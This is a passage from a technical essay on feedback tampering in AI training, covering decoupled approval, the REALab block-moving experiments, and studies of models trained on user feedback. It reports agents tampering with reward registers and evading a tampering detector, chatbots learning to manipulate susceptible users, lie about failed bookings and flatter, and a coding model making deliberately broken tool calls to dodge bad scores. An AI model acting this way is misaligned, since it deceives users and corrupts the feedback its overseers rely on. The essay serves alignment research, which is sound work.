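so tampering pays whenever the shift it brings exceeds the approval it costs. In the cover-letter example, pressing costs 0.3 in worth compared with the plain reply and brings a shift of 0.5.

One remedy would be for the agent to describe each action to a person, who scores it before the agent carries it out. The action then can't corrupt its own score, because the score already exists. But a person would have to answer before every step, which Uesato and colleagues consider impractical. In their method the supervisor can score afterwards:

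1. In state $x$, the policy draws an action $a$ to take and, independently, an action $k$ to ask about.
2. The agent carries out $a$, which leads to state $x'$.
3. The supervisor scores $k$, and the learner receives $\delta(x,k) + c_{x'}$.
4. The update makes $k$ more or less likely according to that score:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\big(\delta(x,k) + c_{x'}\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid x)$$

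Here $\alpha$ is the step size. The update is REINFORCE without a baseline, and it would be ordinary training with approval if $k$ always equaled $a$. Uesato and colleagues call it decoupled approval policy gradients (DA-PG).

### Why the corruption cancels

Their main proposition is that the expected update is the same as it would be without any corruption. The proof takes three steps. Splitting the score into its two parts gives

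$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(x,k) + c_{x'})\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(x,k)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[c_{x'}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid x)\big]$$

The shift $c_{x'}$ depends on the action taken, and the gradient depends on the action queried. The policy drew these independently, so the average of the product is the product of the averages:

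$$\mathbb{E}\big[c_{x'}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[c_{x'}\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid x)\big]$$

The last factor is zero for any policy, because the probabilities of all possible actions always add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid x)\big] = \sum_k \pi_\theta(k\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(k\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(k\mid x)} = \nabla_\theta\sum_k\pi_\theta(k\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

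Only the average of $\delta(x,k)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid x)$ remains, which is the update that true approval alone would give. The shift therefore acts like the baseline $b$ in REINFORCE, which developers can add to or subtract from every rating without changing the average direction of learning.

Both assumptions are necessary because the average doesn't split if the query is the action taken or if the shift depends on the query. In the first case, the corruption term becomes $\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[c_{x'}]$, which pushes the policy to corrupt its feedback more.

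The proposition holds for any policy, including a neural network, but only for the average update. A shift still disturbs each individual update, and large shifts make training noisy. The proposition also doesn't establish where training ends up. For a policy that mixes two fixed strategies with one adjustable weight, Uesato and colleagues show that the expected update never moves the weight towards the less approved strategy. They don't guarantee that a neural network will reach the best policy, since even ordinary training can get stuck.

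The supervisor doesn't have to recognise tampering for decoupled approval to work. Rohin Shah, another DeepMind researcher, gave an example in his Alignment Newsletter of an assistant that learns from satisfaction scores stored in a file it could rewrite. When the assistant asks about rewriting the file, the supervisor only has to notice that this wouldn't help the user, even if they don't realise that it would also corrupt the training.

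### The pressing reply loses

Suppose the model in the cover-letter example presses with probability $p$. Pressure adds 0.5 to the rating of any reply, so under decoupled approval every queried reply's rating rises by $0.5p$ on average. The table compares the two training methods for a model that uses each opening a third of the time.

| First reply | Worth | Average rating if the rated reply is the one sent | Average rating as a separate query |
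|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Softening | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Pressing | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Pressure inflates the average rating by the same amount in both cases, but decoupling spreads the gain over all three replies. The plain reply now scores 0.13 above average and the pressing reply 0.17 below, so the model learns to send the plain one. As it presses less often, the ratings fall back to their true values. The softening reply also scores lower than the plain one, because it gets no credit for turn 2 when the discount factor is zero.

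The user's scale in the example ends at 1, so a plain reply that should get 1.1 under pressure can only get 1. The corruption is then no longer a constant shift, and plain's lead over softening shrinks from 0.1 to $0.1(1-p)$. A model that almost always presses would learn almost nothing about the difference between them. The ceiling can't reverse the order, though, since the reply that would score higher without pressure never scores lower than the other with it. The problem is most severe with thumbs-up buttons, because if pressure gets a thumbs-up for everything, the ratings from pressured turns contain no information.

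### Why Q-learning needs a correction

Uesato and colleagues also built a Q-learning version, DA-QL, which keeps separate running estimates of approval for each state. Drawing the query separately was not enough, because of the Simpson's paradox that misled the myopic Q-learner of Krueger and colleagues.

The test case has two actions. The desired action has a true approval of 1. The corrupting action has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. At any moment, a query about the desired action gets a rating exactly 1 higher on average. But the policy changes over time, and when it favours the corrupting action, it often both takes that action and asks about it. Suppose training has two equally long periods, and in each the policy picks the action it favours 95% of the time.

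| Period | Average rating, desired action | Average rating, corrupting action |
|---|---|---|
| Policy favours the corrupting action | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Policy favours the desired action | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Both periods, each query counted once | 1.95 | 9.05 |
| Both periods, rare queries weighted up | 6.0 | 5.0 |

The desired action outscores the alternatives in each period but scores far below them once the learner pools the queries across periods. The query and the taken action are independent for a given policy, but they are correlated over training as a whole because the policy affects both.

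An importance-sampling correction fixes this by dividing the size of each update by the probability of the query. Actions that the learner rarely asks about then get larger updates, so every period counts equally for every action. In the table, this restores the desired action's lead of 1. The learner must also keep asking about every action with some minimum probability, or the corrected updates would become too large.

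With the correction, the expected change in the estimate $Q(x,k)$ is

$$\beta\,\big(\delta(x,k) + \mathbb{E}[c_{x'}] - Q(x,k)\big)$$

where $\beta$ is the same for every query. If we subtract the same expression for another query $k'$, the corruption drops out. The error in the estimated gap between two actions therefore shrinks on average by a factor of $1-\beta$ at every update in that state. Uesato and colleagues prove that the gap itself converges to the true one:

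$$Q(x,k) - Q(x,k') \;\to\; \delta(x,k) - \delta(x,k')$$

The estimates may stay inflated, but the learner ends up ranking the actions correctly. The proof requires a finite table of states that the learner visits repeatedly. A language model hardly ever gets the same conversation twice, so this guarantee, unlike the proposition about policy gradients, is of little use for chat.

In 100 runs of the two-action test from random starting estimates, the corrected learner preferred the desired action more than 80% of the time in 98 runs, compared with 15 runs without the correction and none with ordinary approval training. DA-PG did so in 95 runs and failed when the starting estimates were so unfavourable that it hardly ever tried the desired action. In 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states and four actions, DA-PG always reached at least 80% of the approving agent's reward, whereas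 ordinary policy gradients with approval did so in 35% of them. The corruption in these tests was built to satisfy the assumption, so the tests check the mathematics but don't measure how often the assumption holds.

### Apples and movable blocks

The REALab platform of Kumar and colleagues is a stricter test because corruption arises from simulated physics instead of a formula in the program. An agent moves around a three-dimensional world and picks up apples. All feedback reaches it through registers, which are pairs of blocks on the floor. The distance between the two blocks encodes the supervisor's number, and the agent can push or carry them like any other object. Moving one block changes only the next reading, while moving the other changes every reading from then on.

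In the main task, Unlock Door, small apples worth 1 each are scattered around a large room. A large apple worth 10 is behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampered with if the reading ever differed by more than 10 from the number the supervisor intended.

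Uesato and colleagues used a simulated supervisor instead of human approval. They first trained an agent with rewards it couldn't corrupt. The approval score for an action was this agent's estimate of the long-term reward, minus the average estimate over all actions. The scores reflect how to solve the task but aren't designed to penalise tampering. The approval agents trained for eight hours, or about 100 million steps. The results are averages over two training runs and 5,000 test episodes.

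| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
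| Secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent went straight to the blocks, carried them around and ignored the apples. The approval agents gathered apples as intended until their route passed a block, then threw it for an immediate gain and went back to the apples. Myopic training had removed the reward for walking to the blocks but not the reward for grabbing one within reach. DA-PG tampered no more often than the agent with secure rewards, which gained nothing by tampering and presumably hit the blocks by accident.

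Most of the improvement over standard training came with the switch to myopic approval, before decoupling was added. That switch also gave the agents a supervisor who already knew the solution, so we can't tell from the table how much myopia contributed by itself. Decoupling then cut tampering from 18% to 6% and from 26% to 12%. There were only two runs, but tampering rates differed by less than 3 points between them for every agent except the standard one, so these reductions probably aren't due to chance. The difference in return between 13.4 and 13.7 could be due to chance.

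Decoupled Q-learning still tampered in 12% of episodes. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the correction works less well when a neural network replaces the table of estimates. Shah thought the excess might be noise, but this is less likely because the results varied little between runs.

Developers might want a method that doesn't depend on spotting tampering, because an agent can learn to evade a detector. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on labelled examples to detect tampering. On a standard agent that it hadn't seen in training, it caught every episode with tampering. When they then trained an agent with a penalty for each detection, the agent learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without being detected in 46% of episodes.

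A second task, Seek-Avoid, involves collecting some objects and avoiding others. Uesato and colleagues trained the supervisor with a penalty for tampering, and the ordinary approval agents tampered in only 1% of episodes, the same as DA-PG. Decoupling may therefore add nothing when the supervisor already penalizes tampering. When they trained the supervisor without the penalty, it often tampered itself, and so did the agents that learned from its approval. Decoupling protects the supervisor's scores from the agent, but it can't correct a supervisor that approves of the wrong behavior.

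### What the blocks leave out

Kumar and colleagues call REALab a valid but incomplete test, because failing it is worrying but an agent that passes may still tamper elsewhere. Agents could solve the tasks without noticing the registers, and they never discovered tampering when the registers were too far from the apples. The researchers therefore had to adjust the distance by hand, and the tampering rates in the table partly reflect that adjustment.

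Conversation is at the other extreme, because a chat model can't do its job without affecting the user's thoughts, and its next sentence can always include some pressure. Kumar and colleagues point out that a robot that moves objects has less occasion to influence its supervisor than a system whose task is to talk to that person. Uesato and colleagues say that myopic approval alone may be enough if opportunities for tampering lie far from the best route through a task, but in chat they are always close to it.

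Shah also pointed out that REALab undoes all tampering when an episode ends, because the blocks return to their places. Nothing resets a reward program that an agent rewrites during training. Decoupling stops training from reinforcing the tampering but can't undo it. Shah therefore thinks the method suits cases where each instance of tampering does little harm and only many instances together are dangerous. He adds that a future system that reasons about its incentives before acting might never tamper if it had no incentive to.

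If a chat model presses one user for a good rating, the harm is small and training can correct it. A reply that permanently changes a rater's taste does more lasting damage. If she only becomes more generous, all her later ratings rise by the same amount and the increase cancels out. But if she comes to prefer flattery, her later ratings will favor flattering replies and train the model to flatter.

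### A reply that raises only its own rating

The registers also can't represent the most worrying kind of influence, in which an agent raises the feedback for particular actions only. Moving a block shifts all feedback by a constant, and Kumar and colleagues say the platform doesn't allow this more selective kind of tampering. Uesato and colleagues call actions that tamper in this way self-aggrandizing, and they think query-independent corruption is too strong an assumption for many real settings.

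Suppose the pressing reply in the cover-letter example changes its method. It tells the user that a good assistant is a forceful one, so a rating rises by 0.5 only if the queried reply is also a pressing one. The plain reply is the only alternative. A queried plain reply always gets 0.6. A queried pressing reply gets 0.3 if the plain reply entered the conversation and 0.8 if a pressing one did, so its average is

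$$0.3\,(1-p) + 0.8\,p = 0.3 + 0.5p$$

This exceeds 0.6 when $p$ is above 0.6. If the model starts by pressing in a third of its replies, pressing averages 0.47, less than plain, so it becomes rarer and its rating falls further. If the model starts at 70%, pressing averages 0.65, becomes more common and takes over. In ordinary training, the reply sent is also the reply rated, so pressing gets 0.8 and plain gets 0.6 from any starting point.

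Decoupling therefore still helps when its assumption fails, but the outcome then depends on the model's initial behavior. Similarly, Uesato and colleagues expect that the guarantee might still hold as long as the policy chooses self-aggrandizing actions with a sufficiently small probability at each step, though they leave the proof to future work. They suspect that this is also why the method worked in REALab, where they don't think the assumption holds exactly.

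In general, a self-raising reply wins when

$$p > \frac{\text{worth it gives up}}{\text{boost to its own rating}}$$

The most dangerous replies are therefore common ones that are only slightly worse than the alternatives. Flattery is more likely to be both than open pressure is. If a flattering reply is 0.05 worse than a plain one, and flattery makes the user rate other flattering replies 0.5 higher, training favors flattery once more than a tenth of the model's replies are flattering. All flattering replies count toward that tenth, because one can raise another's rating even if their wording differs. As training makes a model's replies more alike, two independent samples are more often of the same kind, which weakens the protection from decoupled approval.

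A chat reply can also raise its own rating when the rater reads it. In REALab, the model can query the rating for throwing a block without throwing it, but in chat the rater has to read the queried reply to score it, and a plea for a good rating can work on anyone who reads it. The cover-letter example has so far assumed that pressure works only through the reply that enters the conversation. If pressure works on the rater who reads the queried reply, a queried reply that presses for a good rating gets 0.8 no matter how rarely the model presses, and decoupling doesn't help.

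Decoupled approval thus protects ratings from the effects of carrying out a reply, but does much less to stop the reply's text from persuading the rater. It should help most with models that use tools. If a queried reply would edit the ratings file, book a flight or send a message, it isn't carried out, so the rater can judge the proposal while the file is intact. To limit persuasion, developers could show the rater a neutral description of the reply instead of its text, much as the agent in the person-in-the-loop scheme sends a description of its action, but this wouldn't work for something like a cover letter, which the rater has to read to judge.

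### Judging replies that nobody received

Decoupling makes rating harder even for an honest rater. Uesato and colleagues note that the rater has to imagine what a queried action would have led to, because the agent took a different one. For example, the rater would have to score a program that never ran in the user's project, or advice that the user didn't follow.

The reply that asks a question is worth 0.2 itself and leads to a reply worth 1.0, for a total of 1.2, against 1.1 for a plain draft. If the rater underestimates the benefit of the question by more than 0.1, training will discourage it. In an ordinary conversation, she could learn to forecast better by watching what happens after similar questions, but under decoupling she can do so only when a similar reply happens to be the one sent.

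Uesato and colleagues say that the supervisor should ideally judge an action by assuming that the current policy, rather than a perfect one, will choose the actions that follow. Suppose the model is still poor at using the answers it gets, so that its second reply after the question would be worth only 0.7. The reply that asks the question is then worth 0.9 in total, less than the plain draft, although it will become the better choice as the model improves. The rater's scores would therefore have to change during training, which Uesato and colleagues think people may find unnatural. Their own simulated supervisor scored actions as if the best policy would follow.

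A network can produce 100 million scores with little compute. Uesato and colleagues describe their algorithms as data-inefficient and point out that approval from people is usually expensive.

### What a chat version might look like

Uesato and colleagues don't describe a version for conversations, but one follows from their method. The derivation below uses comparisons because most developers collect ratings that way.

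1. The model draws three replies to the current context, independently of one another.
2. The third reply enters the conversation, and the user answers it.
3. The rater compares the other two.
4. The update makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one.
5. The next turn starts from the context that contains the third reply.

In the usual practice, by contrast, the conversation continues with the reply that the labeller preferred. A comparison already has some of the protection that decoupling provides. If the conversation has put the rater in a good mood, the scores of both replies rise by the same amount, and their difference stays the same:

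$$\big(\delta(x,k_1) + c\big) - \big(\delta(x,k_2) + c\big) = \delta(x,k_1) - \delta(x,k_2)$$

Comparing two replies also avoids the problem that made Q-learning go wrong, because both replies come from the same moment in training. The labeller usually chooses before either reply enters the conversation, so the replies can affect the choice only by being read.

The third reply matters mainly for the contexts that follow. When the conversation continues with the preferred reply, ratings determine which replies end up in later training contexts, as Sparrow's reward threshold did. Suppose the model uses each opening a third of the time and pressing gets 0.8 from anyone who reads it. Pressing then wins every comparison in which it appears, and at least one of the two replies is a pressing one with probability

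$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{5}{9}$$

More than half of the second-turn contexts would contain pressure, although only a third of the model's replies do. Continuing with an independent third reply lowers the share to a third. But when the ratings are sound and labellers recognise pressing as the worst reply, continuing with the preferred reply works better. It puts pressure into only a ninth of the contexts, those where both replies press. The decoupled version still puts it into a third, and the labeller has to continue from a reply that may be worse than the two they have just compared.

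The third reply also weakens replies that raise their own rating only once they are in the conversation. When the labeller compares a plain reply with a pressing one that raises only its own kind, the pressing reply wins only if the third reply was also pressing, which happens with probability $p$. Training therefore favours pressing when $p$ is above 0.5, compared with 0.6 under numerical scores. The difference is larger and reversed for flattery, which must make up half of the model's replies to win under comparisons but only a tenth under scores, because a comparison ignores how large the boost is.

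Whichever way the labeller rates, the model's earlier answers still shape its later training contexts, because the third reply comes from the same policy as the other two and the user responds to it. The discount factor of zero prevents the model from getting credit for this influence, and the independent draw prevents ratings from selecting the contexts. To remove the influence altogether, developers would have to take the third reply from a person, which would turn the design into a form of fixed prefixes that grow with the conversation.

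### Relatives, and the missing test on language models

Decoupled approval is a special case of approval-directed agents, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. These agents learn from a supervisor's opinion of an action that may differ from the one they take. In decoupled approval, the same policy supplies both actions through independent draws. In 2017 Tom Everitt and his co-authors proposed that agents learn from feedback about states other than the one they are in, because an agent in a corrupted state can't trust what it learns there about that state. In their scheme the feedback is about a random state. In decoupled approval it is about the current state, which Uesato and colleagues expect to be more efficient because the agent gets feedback on situations it meets.

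Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke's counterfactual oracles, also from 2017, go further. An oracle is a system that only answers questions. If a person sees an answer, the system never trains on feedback about it, and if the system trains on an answer, no person sees it. When Kumar, Uesato and colleagues announced their two papers on the forum LessWrong, they described decoupled approval as closely related to this idea and to Christiano's. Unlike decoupled approval, the oracle design also stops an answer from influencing training by persuading a reader. But it works only for questions whose answers a program can check without a human reader, which rules out tasks like writing a cover letter.

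Everitt and colleagues analyse a related approach, in which the agent predicts what its reward function would have become if a fixed, harmless policy had been acting in its place, and then optimises that function. In their world of rocks and diamonds, the harmless policy walks to the user and stays there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can work out that the reward function would then favour diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. It has no reason to influence the user's actual corrections, except to make them a better guide to the hypothetical ones. It may also ignore an actual correction that the user wouldn't have made under the harmless policy. Decoupled approval doesn't need this prediction, and Uesato and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method requires only a small change to standard algorithms.

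As of October 2026, there seems to be no published experiment that applies decoupled approval to a language model. MONA comes closest, but its overseer judges the same step that the model takes. Work on standard RLHF has concentrated on other remedies. For example, *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studied models that bias the preference data built from their own replies. It tested repeated rounds of training and more robust reward models, but did not try to separate the rated reply from the one sent. Separating the two wouldn't have helped in those experiments, because the models' biased replies were also their best ones, and a fair rater would still prefer them.

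## Which ways of influencing raters survive all four designs?

If a developer used all four designs at once, each reply would get credit only for its own rating, learners would rotate between conversations, people would have written every prefix, and raters would judge replies that never entered the conversation. Someone would still have to read and score each reply, and three kinds of influence would remain. A reply can win over the person who reads it, a person can carry the effects of one conversation into the next, and a model can influence people even though no rating rewarded it for doing so.

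### Winning over the rater within one reply

The experiments of Williams and colleagues with simulated users show most clearly how this happens. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a training method that learns from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on individual replies and doesn't need comparisons between them. In each round, simulated users talked to the latest version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and gave feedback, and training then made the replies they liked more likely and the others less likely. The rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the 128,000 opening situations, which covered four kinds of use.

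| Environment | Length in turns | What the simulated user wants | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | 1 | Support for a harmful urge, such as theft, violence or drug use | Encourage it, and even advise on how to act on it |
| Political-questions | 1 | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |
| Booking-assistance | 2 | A booking, which fails out of the user's sight | Claim success, cast doubt on the trip, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
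| Action-advice | 2 | Advice on whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks |

The model had already gone through safety training and almost always behaved well at the start. It found the harmful replies within a few rounds by random sampling alone. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

Manipulation appeared in the two one-turn environments even though there was no later turn to influence and three of the four designs were in effect already in place. The episode ended after one reply, another model had written the openings in advance, and there were no later contexts to swap. Decoupled approval wouldn't have helped either, because an encouraging reply pleases the simulated user just as much when it is only submitted for feedback and never sent.

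The replies in these two environments didn't change the users, who already wanted to hear them. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes. The designs fail either way, because they control which ratings count and which text comes next but not how the rater judges.

Most real users wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging drug use. To test whether this protects a model trained on their feedback, the researchers made only some of the therapy users susceptible. The openings contained hints about who they were, for example by implying that a patient was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. When 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and gave the other 98% proper advice. The result also held when the hints didn't mention gullibility.

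The cover-letter example shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose pressure adds 0.5 to the ratings of 2% of users and does nothing to the rest. A model that presses everyone averages only 0.31, well below the 0.6 for the plain reply. But a model that can recognise the susceptible users will press only them and average

$$0.98 \times 0.6 + 0.02 \times 0.8 = 0.604$$

The average rating rises by 0.004, which a developer would hardly notice, while the average worth of the replies falls to 0.594. Training compares replies within the same context, so pressing still has its full advantage of 0.2 in conversations with susceptible users.

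The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety data, even as much as 75% of the training set, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-talk, but it made the model look safer on the same tests.

The evidence from real users is less controlled. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training followed the usual single-reply loop, with a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

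The update did well in offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' reactions. The company called its explanation an early assessment, and because several changes shipped together, nobody outside the company can tell how much the clicks contributed.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, looked for conversations that could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't their own, or to actions that go against their values. The most common severe form appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk got more thumbs-up than average. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless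 replies sometimes preferred the risky ones too. Sharma and colleagues caution that people may want to defer to an assistant, in which case a thumbs-up is sincere even if the advice is bad for them.

Reward models can be misled in the same way, and a direct comparison between one-turn and longer training exists for them. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as a counsellor, using a reward model fitted to the preferences of clinical psychologists. The reward model's score rose throughout training, but the score on MindEval, a separate test of mental-health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of the replies to new conversations began with "Okay", and many asked several questions at once.

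In a second version of the experiment, the model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and training credited each reply with the average score of them all. Baldo and colleagues thought the reward model might now penalise a reply that opened with "Okay" for the third time, since it could see the earlier ones. But MindEval scores again rose and then fell, and the model used some of the same tricks, including the packed questions. Crediting replies for the whole conversation therefore did not cause the problem or fix it.

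### What helps against persuasive replies

Better-informed raters should help most when the model gets higher ratings because the rater can't see something. In booking-assistance, the lie worked because the user never saw the error message. Williams and colleagues tried a related remedy, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by mentioning bad weather at the destination. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter caught most of the openly harmful replies, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

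Baldo and colleagues got better results by updating the filter during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and can describe one new trick that the reward model seems to favour. A smaller model then checks every reply against the current list of tricks, and each one it finds lowers the reply's reward by 0.5. Over the last quarter of training, this raised the average MindEval score from 3.39 to 3.84. The same language model wrote the penalties and graded MindEval, which could have favoured the method, but the gap was just as large with a different grader.

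Correcting the reward model once did not work. The researchers added about 15,000 pairs of replies illustrating the known tricks to its 30,000 training examples and started again. The MindEval score still rose and then fell, and most of the tricks were new. Learning to spot known tricks apparently does not make a rater much harder to fool with new ones.

The updated list would also be slow to catch targeted manipulation. A trick has to appear in replies to at least two prompts before the list can include it, and each check covers 16 prompts. If 2% of prompts came from susceptible users, the chance that a check would include two or more of them is

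$$1 - 0.98^{16} - 16 \times 0.02 \times 0.98^{15} \approx 0.04$$

On average that takes 25 checks, or 125 of the 200 training steps, and the language model would still have to notice the pattern.

Rotating raters makes targeting harder. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will rate its reply, so it can only use tactics that work on annotators in general. If the cover-letter model can't tell who is susceptible, pressing scores $0.3 + 0.5s$ on average, where $s$ is the susceptible share of raters, and beats the plain reply only when $s$ is above 0.6. Rotation stops helping if annotators hold the conversations themselves, because what they write reveals who they are. It also fails against tactics that work on most people. A study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, found that RLHF can lead models to mislead paid annotators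 about factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues argue for rotation but did not test it.

Delaying the rating helps if the persuasion wears off. Suppose the effect of pressure halves every day. A user who rates the pressing reply $d$ days later gives it

$$0.3 + 0.5 \times 2^{-d}$$

which drops below 0.6 after about 18 hours. Sharma and colleagues describe users who sent messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, one of them saying "it wasn't me". A rating at that point would probably have been lower than one given on the spot. But they also describe users who adopted conspiracy theories that the assistant had endorsed and then acted on them. Waiting would not correct those users' ratings.

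### Influence that outlasts the conversation

No reset changes the person who gives the ratings, so a user who has become easier to please may rate the next conversation generously too. Many products also store information about users and add it to later conversations, so those conversations don't start from a clean context. OpenAI said that this memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Memory also lets a model recognise a susceptible user. Williams and colleagues suggest that someone could, even unintentionally, train a model through feedback to behave harmfully only towards people with that user's profile.

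Software can also carry influence between conversations. For example, if several copies of a model can write to the same files, they are not separate in the way context swapping requires.

Retraining on live users can carry influence from one version of a model to the next. The most detailed account of this practice is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026), which describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Within each round, the reinforcement learning resembles the fixed-prefix design, but the stored conversations come from users of recent versions. In a trial, training on prefixes from the latest version's conversations raised use per active user by 10.6% compared with prefixes from older versions, so Meta has a good reason to keep refreshing them.

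The selection of versions covers a longer period than the training does. For each new version or promising change in training, Nie and colleagues typically gave about 10% of users the new model for a week and compared them with a control group. They measured how regularly people used the characters and how much active users used them. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised both measures, by up to 8.8% and 19.4% respectively. Because these measures cover all of a person's conversations during the week, the comparison works as an outer loop and would favour a model that changed its users in ways that brought them back. The researchers didn't measure users' standards, so their results don't show whether any version did this.

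Suppose a softened user in the cover-letter example stays softened and rates everything 0.4 higher in later conversations. A developer compares two models on separate groups of users, one that always opens with softening and one that always opens with a plain draft. Each user has ten conversations, and the developer averages the ratings of the first replies. The softening model gets 0.5 in the first conversation and 0.9 in the other nine, for an average of 0.86, while the plain model gets 0.6 every time. If every conversation had a new user, the averages would be 0.5 and 0.6, and the plain model would win. Rotating raters therefore corrects the comparison, but the developer no longer learns how people fare over a week with the model.

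New users are also hard to find. When ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, most people who might have rated its next version had probably talked to earlier ones. If those conversations led people to prefer flattery, the more flattering model gets higher ratings, even when the developer assigns users to models at random.

Meta uses two kinds of rotation that are easier to arrange. Some of its annotators judge the last reply in a conversation that somebody else had, so the reply can't benefit from any rapport the model built with them earlier. When annotators compare two models in live conversation before a release, the program picks one of the two replies at random to continue with, so the rating doesn't decide what comes next, as with decoupled approval. This keeps the conversation history from favouring either model, but both models' replies still affect the same annotator.

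Delayed ratings are riskier when a model permanently changes a user's standards than when it gives a single persuasive reply. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would expose flattery that people tire of. But if the model has made users less critical, their later ratings would be less critical too, and the model would score well on long-term satisfaction.

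Late ratings also tend to go to the wrong reply. Nie and colleagues found that users often give no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and save it for the final answer, so a model that predicts thumbs-up scores long answers above clarifying questions. Users also tend to click at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, which rewards flattery. And models that predict users' reactions relied too heavily on how satisfied the user seemed in earlier turns. For these reasons, the researchers used the predictions only to help choose examples for an earlier training stage, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

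A better delayed measure would depend less on the user's mood. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its programming model Composer on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that in a test with live users, the share of the model's edits still in the user's code later on rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Bad code tends to fail whatever the user thinks of the assistant, so the share of edits that remain is hard to raise by charming the user, though an overly trusting user might still leave bad code in place. Conversations about relationships or health rarely have a comparable measure.

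Cursor's loop is also much faster than Meta's. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, and it has said that each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab, its model for suggesting code as the user types. Fast rounds keep the training data close to the current model's behaviour, but they leave little time for slow effects on users to show up before the next update.

Jackson and colleagues describe two tricks that Composer learned from live training. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail, to avoid a bad score. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Clarifying questions usually earn too little reward under a credit reset, but here they earned too much. Both tricks raise the model's reward within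 the turn where it uses them, so resets, swapping and fixed prefixes wouldn't have prevented them. Decoupled approval would have removed the gain from broken calls only if Cursor had still scored the broken calls it queried.

The Cursor team found both tricks and changed the reward. They argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because users with real work to do complain. This is plausible for programming, where users find out fairly soon whether the code works. It is less convincing for companionship or personal advice, where the people most affected may be the most satisfied and so may not complain.

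### Influence that no rating rewarded

Removing the incentive for a behaviour doesn't stop it if the behaviour has another cause. For example, Nie and colleagues tried to reduce emojis in their model's replies by deleting all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it. The reward model could then no longer favour emojis directly, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the model had copied the style of earlier turns in the stored conversations and amplified it.

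The experiment doesn't fully prove this, because the reward model may have favoured a cheerful tone that tends to come with emojis. But cleaning the prefixes does seem to work. When the team removed or reduced overused phrases such as "OMG" in the prefixes and other training text, those phrases became 60% less common in conversations with users. Fixed prefixes therefore pass on whatever habits the stored text contains.

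Baldo and colleagues saw a similar effect in a creative-writing task where the model reasoned in text before writing a story. The reward model scored only the story, but during training the share of reasoning texts that named the online forum the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%. Training rewards the reasoning indirectly, through the story that follows it, so habits can spread to text the reward model doesn't score.

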